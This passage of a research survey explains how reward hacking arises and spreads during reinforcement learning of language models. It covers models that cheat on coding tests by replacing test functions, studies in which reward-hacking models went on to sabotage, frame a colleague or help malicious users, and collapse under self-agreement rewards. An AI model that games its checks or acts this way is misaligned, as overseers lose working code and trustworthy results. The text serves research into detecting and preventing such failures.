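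The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. But estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 samples on each of 992 problems. These roughly one million rollouts are about as many as 20 average runs of the larger model generate, though the estimation didn't involve updating the model. Deng and colleagues don't report the GPU-hours it took.

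SimHack also needs reference runs on the same problems, with a detector that recognizes the exploit, so it can't predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has identified.

### What brings onset forward

Onset came earlier when Deng and colleagues sampled more rollouts per problem. If a model cheats 1% of the time, the chance of at least one cheating rollout is 15% in a group of 16 and 47% in a group of 64, so training has more opportunities to reinforce the cheating. But going from 16 to 64 also quadruples the rollouts per step, so onset at an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer rollouts.

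The exploit also took hold earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when there are few honest solutions to compete with the exploit. Wu and Tang's limits on honest reward support that explanation, although Deng and colleagues didn't test it directly.

In real runs, four new problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. The model also produced slightly more honest solutions before onset.

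Golechha and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty sped up the takeover. They also tried six versions of the prompt, some allowing cheating and some discouraging it. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged it.

Exploits don't always take over quickly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, one trick worked on every problem. A universal exploit may spread faster because every success reinforces the same behavior, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

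### Is the takeover sudden?

Most of these experiments don't report how long the middle 80% of the decline took, but some report enough to compare it roughly with the cutoff of a tenth of the run. In Prime Intellect's runs, use of "silver" typically rose from near zero to half of all answers in about 20 steps. That is a fifth of the 100-step run, and the rise wasn't yet complete.

Beigi and colleagues measured the true reward with a fuller set of tests. The pass rate on those tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. The fall seems to have taken most of the second half of the roughly 200-step run, although they call it a collapse. It began well before cheating became common. At first, the model increasingly wrote partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and outright cheating took over later. Their curves average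 several runs, so a single run may have changed faster.

These takeovers are too slow to count as sudden, but a check every 50 steps could still miss the whole rise of "silver."

A takeover is not always permanent. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the model learn to cheat, lose almost all its reward and then learn to cheat again. They have no explanation for this.

### Does broader misbehavior start at the same step?

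An exploit may also affect how a model behaves outside coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about three exploits, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, then trained it on the company's own coding tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarizes the result as strong and consistent misbehavior on every test, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

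Golechha and colleagues add that the documents alone did not raise the misbehavior score in that experiment, so the increase must have come later, during reinforcement learning. Neither account says whether the score rose at the same step as the cheating.

In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the early signal came about 40 steps before sustained cheating and about 45 steps before misbehavior rose on questions unrelated to coding, so the two changes were only about five steps apart. That is consistent with the two starting together, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the misbehavior.

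When Golechha and colleagues repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models, the models consistently cheated but didn't consistently misbehave in other ways. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases on the other three. In two of the four models, the misbehavior score rose after training on the documents, before the model began learning to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested every checkpoint in only one run, so most of their results can't show when the behavior changed.

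Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models without such documents. Both learned to cheat often, but their scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests stayed near zero, except for one kind of misbehavior that one model had already shown before training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that OpenAI's reward-hacking models scored 0% on its main test of misalignment. Cheating can therefore take over a model's coding without visibly changing its behavior elsewhere.

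## Why do models rewarded for agreeing with themselves collapse?

The coding exploits took advantage of a flawed test that stayed the same throughout training. Instead of using a test, some methods have the model answer each question several times and reward it for agreeing with itself or for being confident, so the standard of correctness changes along with the model. For hundreds of steps this can work almost as well as training with an answer key, but then the model may start giving the same answer to every question.

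### Majority vote as a reward

Answer keys are expensive, and for very hard problems nobody may have one. With a majority-vote reward, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer serves as a temporary key. A solution $y$ earns

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model solves a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Solutions ending in 12, the majority answer, earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Under GRPO, the rewarded solutions have an advantage of 0.77 and the others −1.29, so 12 becomes more likely even if the right answer is 15.

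In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems. At each step, the model typically wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. With each training set, accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about double the starting model's. For two of the sets, this peak matched the one reached by training with correct answers. When the model trained on the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final accuracy of a model trained with correct answers.

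*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why a reward that is often wrong works so well by looking at whole batches of problems. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems in the batch. Wrong votes on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes push in a common direction.

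They tested this by changing the correctness labels on about 20% of a model's solutions. When they chose the labels at random, the expected update kept its direction, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 to the update from correct labels (sampling error can push an estimate above 1). When they instead marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% of labels changed by this rule, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction.

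Majority vote can therefore work despite many errors, as long as they differ from problem to problem. The extreme case of a shared error is a model giving the same answer to every problem. Wilson and colleagues' main analysis covers only the first 20 training steps, which is too early to see a collapse like the one on DAPO.

### From a peak to a single answer

When accuracy collapsed in the DAPO run, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If every solution ends in 7, then 7 is always the majority answer and every solution earns the full reward, so the model can earn it without doing any mathematics.

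Another model could still reason correctly after its accuracy collapsed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, with majority vote as the reward. Accuracy rose, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 needs 68.4 grams of sucrose in 100 grams of water, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Rahman and colleagues report that the model answered 0 whatever the question was.

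A test that grades only final answers can't distinguish these two models, although one could still solve the problems and the other apparently couldn't. Neither was likely to recover with further training, because when all solutions earn the same reward, only the KL penalty changes the model, and that penalty was weak in both experiments.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried a fixed answer key. They stored the starting model's majority-vote answer to each problem and trained against those answers. Many of them were presumably wrong, yet training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary majority vote. With a fixed key, answering 0 to everything earns reward only on problems whose stored answer is 0. The collapse therefore seems to depend on the key changing with the model, and wrong answers in the key aren't enough to cause it.

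### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

Majority vote is one of several rewards that a model can generate for itself. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of them by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same DAPO problems, with training settings tuned separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How the model got worse |
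|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform, on average | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Ever shorter answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

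The probability reward favors short answers because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12, so the model can roughly triple its reward by leaving out half of its reasoning.

The entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can improve its score by adding easily predicted padding. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then repeats one phrase for 300 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average drops to 0.13 and the reward rises, although the solution is no better.

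He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability would probably remove the preference for short answers. But the average log-probability is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition in their own comparison, so averaging would probably replace short answers with repetitive ones.

Models trained with majority vote and self-certainty declined gradually instead of collapsing, but only for one pass through the data, or about 250 steps. When He and colleagues combined all the settings that had made majority vote more stable and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty led to collapse in every case, including a 1.5-billion-parameter math model that collapsed after about 200 steps but remained stable under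 majority vote. How a model fails therefore depends on the model and the settings as well as on the reward.

Step counts from different experiments are also hard to compare. He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after the model had worked on roughly 68,000 problems, counting repeats. Shafayat and colleagues' model, which trained on 16 problems per step, had worked on only 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy peaked.

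How quickly a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. He and colleagues trained seven models under settings chosen to speed up the collapse, and recorded the step at which the majority-vote reward matched actual correctness less than 1% of the time. This ranged from step 14 to step 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, so He and colleagues propose the test as a way to choose a starting model that takes little compute.

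Rahman and colleagues found that only math-specialized models held up when rewarded by majority vote. A weaker model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, held up better after they trained it on worked solutions, and better still if they had first trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

### Why sharpening alone predicts a plateau

He and colleagues explain the collapse as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer on one problem and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. An idealized update, which fully optimizes the current reward, changes $p$ to

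$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% in three updates. He et al. state a theorem that $p$ approaches 1 at a geometric rate. But real training takes much smaller steps, and the theorem assumes only that the majority answer stays the same and that $p$ rises at each step. These assumptions don't guarantee the result, because $p$ could keep rising and still converge to a value below 1.

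The answer that leads at the start doesn't always win, either. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated a question with two close leaders, and the runner-up won in 30% of runs. When each answer has its own adjustable parameter, they show that for small training steps

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

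where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. A gap equal to the noise, $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, gives the runner-up a 16% chance. After one answer had clearly won, the outcome was stable. Hwang and colleagues trained real language models on sets of up to 64 questions, and in the sets they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 settled questions changed its answer.

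Sharpening explains how a model becomes certain of wrong answers, but it doesn't explain falling accuracy. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60% of problems, while a single solution is right 45% of the time. If the model settles on the majority answer to every problem, its accuracy rises from 45% to 60% and stays there.

Experiments by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In another experiment, they trained with majority vote on 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority answer was wrong. The model became confidently wrong on those problems, but it didn't collapse, and its scores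 on two separate math tests improved. Collapse must therefore involve interaction between problems.

### Collapse depends on the number of problems

He and colleagues trained the same model with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and each problem in the largest about once. For this model and these settings, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Results for the three smallest sets were consistent across three random seeds.

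Shafayat et al. suggest that small sets are safe because the model soon agrees with itself on nearly every question, as theirs did on a test set of 30. The reward then stops providing a signal, so training doesn't push the model toward a single answer it can give to every question. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model still disagrees with itself. He et al. think that training on a small set only changes how the model handles those problems. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Neither explanation predicts how large a set must be for the model to collapse.

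### A theory of collective collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives such a number from a simplified model with $N$ yes-or-no problems. The policy's preference on problem $i$ is a number $z_i$, positive for yes and negative for no, and the probability of yes is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. The preference has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$. All problems share the parameter $v$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of this shared part. In a language model, $v$ might be a general tendency to answer 0.

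With three samples per problem, majority vote changes the preference at an average rate proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This push is zero when yes and no are equally likely, grows as one answer takes the lead and fades again as the policy becomes certain. Each $u_i$ receives only its own problem's share of the training, or $1/N$ of the total. The shared parameter receives a push from every problem. Together,

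$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems.

If half the problems lean toward yes and half lean equally toward no, their pushes on $v$ cancel. But suppose chance moves $v$ slightly toward yes. The model becomes a little more certain on the yes-leaning problems and a little less certain on the no-leaning ones. While the model is still undecided, more certainty means a stronger push, so the yes-leaning problems outweigh the others and move $v$ further toward yes. This continues until the preferred answers reach a probability of about 79%. Beyond that, more certainty means a weaker push, and the shared bias shrinks.

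Whether the policy collapses depends on which happens first. Either each problem settles on its own answer, or the shared bias grows large enough to change the answers of the problems that lean the other way. Adding problems slows the settling but not the growth of the bias, so the bias has longer to build up. The critical number of problems is about

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

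where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance bias, $a$ is the initial strength of the preferences and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $a = 0.5$, so the preferred answer starts at a probability of 62%. Then $F(a)$ is 0.0576, and $\ln(0.0962/0.0576)$ is 0.514. The critical number is $4.61/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 900 problems. With 100 problems, the initial bias of 0.01 would grow only to 0.017 before the problems settled. With 900, it would grow to about 1, which is enough to change the answer to yes on problems that leaned toward no.

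In Ding's simulations with the same $\lambda$ and $a$, the threshold was lower, at about 536 problems, partly because the formula requires the bias to reach 1, although a smaller bias is enough to change the answers. Solving the equations exactly for $\delta = 0.01$ gives about 700. The random bias in the simulations also seems to have been about 0.02, though Ding inferred that value from the simulated threshold.

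The formula is better at predicting how the threshold changes. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the simulated threshold from 5,750 problems to 60. Starting the preferred answers at 75% instead of 54% raised the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740, while increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled it. No simulated run collapsed when the preferred answers started at 80% or higher.

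A result from Shafayat and colleagues is consistent with initial confidence playing a role. They trained on the one-third of DAPO problems where the starting model agreed with itself most often, and saw no reward hacking over three passes through the data. The smaller dataset might also have helped, but about 5,800 problems is still far more than the number at which He and colleagues' model failed.

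Ding's theory may be compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes cancel out, because the cancellation wasn't perfect. Over nine training steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for updates based on correct answers. A small shared error like this could be the bias that grows over a longer run, although nine steps are too few to tell.

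### Where the theory's predictions failed

Ding did not measure $\lambda$ or $\delta$ in a pretrained language model, so the formula can't yet be compared with He and colleagues' range of 128 to 512 problems. The closest test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network read six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. In each of 924 runs, Ding first trained it briefly with correct answers, then switched to majority vote.

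The runs support the proposed cause. Ding built one version of the network so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. After Ding added a strong shared parameter to this version, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

Predicting which networks would collapse was much harder. Ding measured each network before majority-vote training and used the measurements in the simplified model to predict the outcome for 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems. The predictions were right for 71% of them, slightly worse than the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved. The simplified model gave an average collapse probability of 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. For one network that started out confident, the model predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

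The measurements were more useful for ranking runs by their risk of collapse. When a run that collapsed was compared with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk 87% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from recognizing the networks without a shared parameter, which is easier than predicting how many problems a particular network can handle.

One reason for the errors is that training changes how problems influence each other. When a network becomes more certain on one problem, it can also become more certain of its existing answers to others, which protects against collapse. In one network, this protection fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data, so measurements taken before training soon became outdated. But these influences changed much less in the confident network with 17 collapses, and Ding has no tested explanation for those collapses.

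Ding also tried to prevent the collapse with a bonus for a balanced mix of yes and no answers in each batch. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs ended with the network giving nearly the same answer to everything. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to about the level of guessing. The networks had become confident in a rule that split the problems evenly between yes and no but had nothing to do with the sums. Checking only whether one answer dominated would have missed this failure.

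## Why is the decline gradual in some cases and sudden in others?

Each training step changes a model's parameters only slightly, even in runs that end in collapse. A sudden decline therefore requires a mechanism that turns small parameter changes into a large change in behavior. Researchers have proposed several, and more than one can act in the same run. Some produce a jump between models or settings, which doesn't necessarily mean a fast decline during training.

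### Trading a little quality for a little score

Some flaws come in any amount. An image can be slightly or extremely oversaturated, and an answer can contain one padded sentence or twenty. Let $x$ be the amount of such a feature, and suppose that

$$\text{true reward} = 10x - 5x^2 \qquad\qquad \text{proxy reward} = 10x - 2.5x^2$$

Quality is highest at $x = 1$, but the proxy keeps rising until $x = 2$. Going from 1 to 1.1 raises the proxy reward by 0.475 points and lowers quality by only 0.05 points. Each further step lowers quality by a little more than the one before.

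Suppose $x$ starts at 0 and each training step closes 0.5% of the remaining distance to 2. Quality peaks at 5 around step 139 and is close to zero by step 1,000. The middle 80% of the decline takes about 475 steps, nearly half the run.

This fits the gradual decline in aesthetic scores, over roughly 3,000 steps, when Hong and colleagues trained image models with an object detector or a prompt-matching score as the reward. It also fits the smooth overoptimization curves for language models, but not the collapse in Hong and colleagues' run with the human-preference score HPS as the reward.

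A continuous trade-off can still cause a fast decline. If each step closed 5% of the distance instead of 0.5%, the same loss would take about 50 steps, which counts as sudden in a 1,000-step run.

### A rare exploit grows slowly, then quickly

A rollout either replaces the test function or doesn't, and training changes only the share of rollouts that do. Let $h$ be this share and $z = \ln[h/(1-h)]$ its log-odds, and suppose the exploit always earns one point more than honest work.

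Under ordinary policy gradient, which follows the slope of the average reward, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(1-h)$$

At $h$ = 0.1%, the rate is 0.001. At 50% it is 0.25, or 250 times faster. The exploit grows slowly while it is rare because few rollouts contain it, so training has little to reinforce. Solving the equation gives

$$\text{elapsed time} = \text{change in } (2z + 2\sinh z)$$

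Natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how much it changes the output distribution. The log-odds of the exploit then rise at a constant rate of 1, no matter how rare it is.

GRPO falls between the two. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive its average behavior from the way it divides rewards by their standard deviation. For an exploit that always pays and honest attempts that always fail, their equation becomes

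$$\frac{dh}{dt} = [h(1-h)]^{3/2}$$

This assumes that each group of rollouts is large enough to include the exploit. With 16 rollouts and an exploit rate of 0.1%, 98% of groups contain no exploit and so do not reinforce it. The last row below averages over such random groups. Time units differ between training rules, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| Training rule | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Time from 10% to 90% | Second time as a share of the time from 0.1% to 90% |
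|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | 6.9 | 4.4 | 48% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 63 | 11 | 16% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | about 270 | 12 | 4% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1,013 | 27 | 3% |

Under ordinary policy gradient, the exploit takes nearly the whole run to reach 10%, and then takes over in 27 time units. A tenfold higher starting rate shortens the time to reach 10% from 1,013 units to 108, but the takeover still takes 27.

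Prime Intellect's results for rewarded words provide a rough test of the calculation. A word that initially appeared in 0.31% of stories took about 4 times as long to reach half of all stories as one that initially appeared in 7.81%. The calculation predicts 20 times as long for ordinary policy gradient, 5.7 for GRPO with very large groups and 2.3 for natural policy gradient. The starting rate affected the measured times less than ordinary policy gradient implies, though the 0.31% figure is based on only two stories.

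Competition from other behaviors can lengthen the wait. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the policy initially chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those percentages were swapped, it first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

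### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the outcome

The growth calculation assumes a fixed reward gap, but the gap is rarely fixed in real training. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the gap is 0.5 instead of 1, and all the times in the table double under ordinary policy gradient. If honest attempts nearly always succeed, the exploit has almost no advantage. This effect is consistent with Wu and Tang's finding that cheating took over sooner when they limited the reward for honest solutions. It may also help explain why Deng and colleagues couldn't predict onset from the initial cheating rate alone.

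Success on honest solutions can also change how often the model cheats, because both behaviors depend on the same parameters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives an equation for the exploit's share $q$ of the answers that a checker accepts. With $z$ now the log-odds of $q$, and $p$ the share of all answers accepted,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(L + qB)$$

$B$ is never negative. It measures how much the parameter changes that favor the exploit differ from those that favor correct answers. $L$ is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors the exploit over correct answers, and negative if it has the opposite effect.

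The term $qB$ creates a feedback loop, since a larger exploit share strengthens the push toward the exploit. A negative $L$ can hold this back only while the share is small enough. With $L = -0.1$ and $B = 1$, an exploit that makes up 9% of accepted answers shrinks, while one at 11% grows. Two runs that differ only by chance could therefore end in opposite ways. In a real network, $L$ and $B$ also change during training, so the tipping point moves.

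Correctness can fall while the reward rises. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are exploits, so 40% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 55% and the share of exploits among accepted answers rises to 30%, only 38.5% of all answers are correct. In general, this happens when the shift toward exploits removes more correct answers than the rise in acceptance adds.

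A flawed checker doesn't always start this loop. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding tests that accept some wrong programs but still favor correct ones on average. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow in any of its three families of experiments, and it fell slightly in one.

Rad and colleagues predict this from one number:

$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

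In one mathematical model, wrong answers die out when $J$ is positive and take over when it is negative. Researchers tested this prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python problems for 1,410 steps and randomly flipping some of the rewards. The language model started with an accuracy of about 12.8%. The results are averages over five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
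|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Rad and colleagues call the change at $J = 0$ a sharp phase transition. As the checker gets worse, the final outcome of training changes sharply at that point, but their equation predicts that accuracy changes most slowly during training when $J$ is near 0. A KL penalty replaces the all-or-nothing outcome with a stable mixture of right and wrong answers.

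A positive $J$ also gives less protection against an exploit than against scattered errors. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.85. If one kind of wrong program always passes and the model solves only 20% of problems honestly, submitting that kind of program still earns far more reward than an honest attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also warns that averages can hide problems on particular tasks. In one run that looked harmless overall, nearly half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs.

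### A better strategy comes within reach

Pan and colleagues give a different explanation for the sharp drops they observed. A more capable policy can carry out a strategy that a weaker one can't, such as parking a car on the ramp to raise average speed. Once that strategy earns more proxy reward than the alternatives, the best choice under the proxy switches to it entirely.

Suppose honest work earns 5 points of both proxy and true reward. A shortcut earns 10 points of proxy reward when it works, nothing when it fails, and no true reward either way. If the shortcut works 49% of the time, it averages 4.9 points of proxy reward, so honest work scores higher. At 51%, the shortcut averages 5.1 and scores higher. The highest achievable average proxy reward has risen by only 0.1 point, but the true reward of the policy that achieves it has dropped from 5 to 0.

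The switch can still be slow in training. If the shortcut works 51% of the time, its advantage is only 0.1 point. Under ordinary policy gradient, it would take 266 time units to grow from 10% to 90% of rollouts, compared with fewer than 7 if it worked 90% of the time. A model just past the threshold might finish training before the shortcut becomes common, so the drop would appear only in larger models.

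That might explain a detail in Pan and colleagues' results. At their thresholds, the proxy reward rose rapidly while the true reward fell. If the policies had switched as soon as the new strategy earned slightly more proxy reward, the proxy should have risen only slightly. The larger networks may instead have switched when the new strategy already earned much more, or they may have become much more skilled at it over a small range of sizes.

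A KL penalty makes the switch to the shortcut more gradual. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the shortcut's starting odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the shortcut's reward minus the alternative's and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting odds are even and the gap goes from −0.1 to 0.1. The shortcut's share rises from 47.5% to 52.5% with $\beta = 1$, but from 0.7% to 99.3% with $\beta = 0.02$.

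Capability switching fits the four sharp drops in the traffic and COVID tasks, which all appeared between finished policies. It might also happen within a training run, because training makes a model more capable. Wu and Tang's models switched to replacing tests with ones that always passed. This could be an example, but the switch may not have needed any new capability.

### Two stable states

In the explanations so far, a policy moves toward whatever currently earns more. Some policies instead have two states, either of which can persist under the same settings. Small changes then have little effect until the policy leaves one state and moves all the way to the other.

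Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work this out for a model rewarded for agreeing with itself. For a question with $n$ possible answers, each answer's reward is the probability that another sample matches it. A second term, which they call exploration, pulls the policy toward giving every answer the same probability, with a strength of $c$. If one answer has the share $M$ and the others split the rest equally, the two forces balance when

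$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The even split, with $M = 1/n$, is also a balance point at every value of $c$, but it is stable only when $c$ is above $1/n$. The formula's solutions with $M$ above one half are also stable, and they exist up to $c = n/[4(n-1)]$.

With ten answers, these two limits are 0.10 and 0.278. The table shows the effect of slowly lowering $c$ from a high value and then slowly raising it again.

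| Exploration strength $c$ | Leading answer's share while lowering $c$ | Leading answer's share while raising $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 66% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 84% |
| 0.09 | 91% | 91% |

When exploration $c$ falls just below 0.10, the leading share jumps from 10% to about 90%. The policy shows hysteresis, meaning that it depends on past values of $c$ as well as the present one. Returning $c$ to 0.15 or 0.20 doesn't undo the jump, and the policy spreads out again only when $c$ exceeds 0.278.

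Between the limits, whether an answer takes over depends on its starting share. An answer that starts with a 20% share takes over unless $c$ is above 0.178, and one that starts with 30% takes over unless $c$ is above 0.233.

The table shows a jump between final states, but the change within a single run can also be abrupt. Suppose $c$ is 0.09, slightly too low, and one answer starts with a 10.1% share. Under natural policy gradient, that share takes about 240 time units to reach 18%, then only 17 more to reach 83%. Someone watching the run would see almost no change for most of it, then a jump that no change in settings preceded.

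Hwang and Hwang tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that answered 64 ten-option questions with single letters. Training compared answers in groups of 16, which lowers the predicted limits on exploration strength to 0.0875 and 0.243. Every run that started with spread-out answers collapsed when exploration strength was below the lower limit, and no run stayed collapsed above the upper limit. When they slowly strengthened exploration in a collapsed model, it recovered at or very near the predicted value in four runs with different random seeds. When they held exploration strength fixed, however, collapsed models recovered below the predicted limit.

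A similar threshold appeared when a model wrote full solutions to 128 math problems. Theory predicted that a bonus for rare answers would prevent collapse to one answer if its strength exceeded 0.514, and the measured threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.6. At 0.6, at most 1.9% of the tracked problems had collapsed after 200 steps, compared with 66% to 79% without the bonus. Adding the same bonus after GRPO had divided the reward by its standard deviation gave almost no protection, and 62% to 77% of the problems collapsed.

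GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which can also make a collapse accelerate. The standard deviation of a majority-vote reward falls from 0.5 when half the answers match the majority to about 0.1 when 99% do. GRPO doesn't rescale the KL penalty, so the penalty becomes about five times weaker relative to the reward as the answers converge.

Two stable states may plausibly explain the late collapses under majority-vote rewards. But Hwang and Hwang's theory treats each question separately, so it doesn't explain why most questions in their letter experiment moved to the same letter. That requires an influence between questions, such as the shared bias in Ding's theory.

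### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to its starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that this protection can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ on the starting model's outputs. Another model behaves the same way except that a fraction $5/t$ of its outputs have errors above $t$. These outputs alone raise the average proxy reward by at least about 5, however large $t$ is, while the KL divergence between the two models approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the error is light-tailed, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence does not approach zero.

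| Error threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0006 | 5.0 |

In the last row, the whole gain in proxy reward comes from one output in 20,000. The other outputs are no better than before, so training has achieved nothing, but the high score and low KL divergence don't show this.

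This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Only one in a million of the starting model's outputs has an error above 1,000, so at 256 rollouts per step, one would appear about every 3,900 steps. GRPO also limits the effect of a single extreme score, because the advantage of one rollout in a group of 16 can't exceed 3.87. Without that limit, a single output could cause a very large update, which is one way a decline might become sudden.

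Quality could also fall after an initial improvement. If developers hold KL divergence at a fixed level, a policy that has found extreme outputs can raise its score by making them more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues think true quality would then probably return to about its starting level. Under an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, possibly along with quality.

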